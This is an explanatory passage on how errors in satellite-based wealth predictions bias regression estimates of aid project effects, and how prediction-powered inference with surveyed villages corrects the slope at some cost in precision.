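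To see what prediction errors do to such a study, let y be a place's true wealth, ŷ the prediction and x the thing whose effect the researcher wants to know, such as whether the place has an aid project. The error is d = ŷ − y. For an ordinary regression with x as the explanatory variable,

slope of ŷ on x = slope of y on x + slope of d on x

If a map's errors are unrelated to the explanatory variable x, the estimated slope is right on average, and random errors in the outcome only make it less precise. But a map's errors usually follow patterns, and several of these can distort the slope.

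Shrinkage makes effects look too small. If projects raise wealth by 10 points and the predictions capture only 60% of such differences, the estimated effect is 6 points. Ratledge and colleagues had to correct for this in their study of power lines in Uganda.

Projects that are visible from space can have the opposite problem. Suppose a new power line raises households' wealth by 2 points, but the brighter night-time images raise the prediction by 5. The regression would overstate the power line's effect by 3 points. A clinic that saves families money might not change the images, and the regression would show no effect.

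The worst case is a study of something the model used as a feature. For example, a researcher who regresses the RWI on road density will find a relationship partly because the model used roads to calculate the wealth estimates.

Antar and colleagues chose the wealth index over night-time lights because lights are biased towards infrastructure projects over health or education projects. The wealth estimates should reduce that bias but may not remove it, since they also come from satellite images. Their preferred analysis compares places that gain a project with places whose status doesn't change. In it, the World Bank's health projects had the clearest positive effect, while the estimated effect of Chinese energy projects was close to zero. That could mean that households gained nothing, or that the map can't detect their gains. Earlier tests of predicted change in Africa make the second explanation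 hard to dismiss.

Treating predictions as data also makes results look too certain. A regression on a map's millions of cells gives a tiny standard error that doesn't account for the errors the cells share.

A researcher can correct the slope with a sample of places that have both a prediction and a measurement. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose a regression of predicted wealth on projects across a whole country gives an effect of 3.0 points. In 500 surveyed villages, the researcher regresses the error, d, on projects and gets 1.2, which means the predictions exaggerate the effect by 1.2 points. The corrected estimate is 3.0 − 1.2, or 1.8.

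The correction works only if the surveyed villages represent the places in the study and the model has not trained on them. The model's errors are unusually small in villages it trained on, so using those villages would make the correction too small. This is a problem for African wealth maps, because the DHS clusters that could supply the measurements have usually supplied the training data too.

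The corrected estimate is also less precise than the original. If the standard errors of the two slopes are 0.2 and 0.5 and the slopes are independent, the corrected effect has a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.5²), or 0.54. A high R² still makes this estimate more precise than one made without the map. With an R² of 0.75, the prediction errors have half the standard deviation of wealth itself, so the same 500 villages without a map would give a standard error of about 1.0. The map makes them as informative as about 1,700 villages without one. If the study concerns changes over time and the map's R² for change is only 0.31, as it was for Tempov in Malawi with few labels from the earlier census, the map makes the 500 villages only as informative as about 700.
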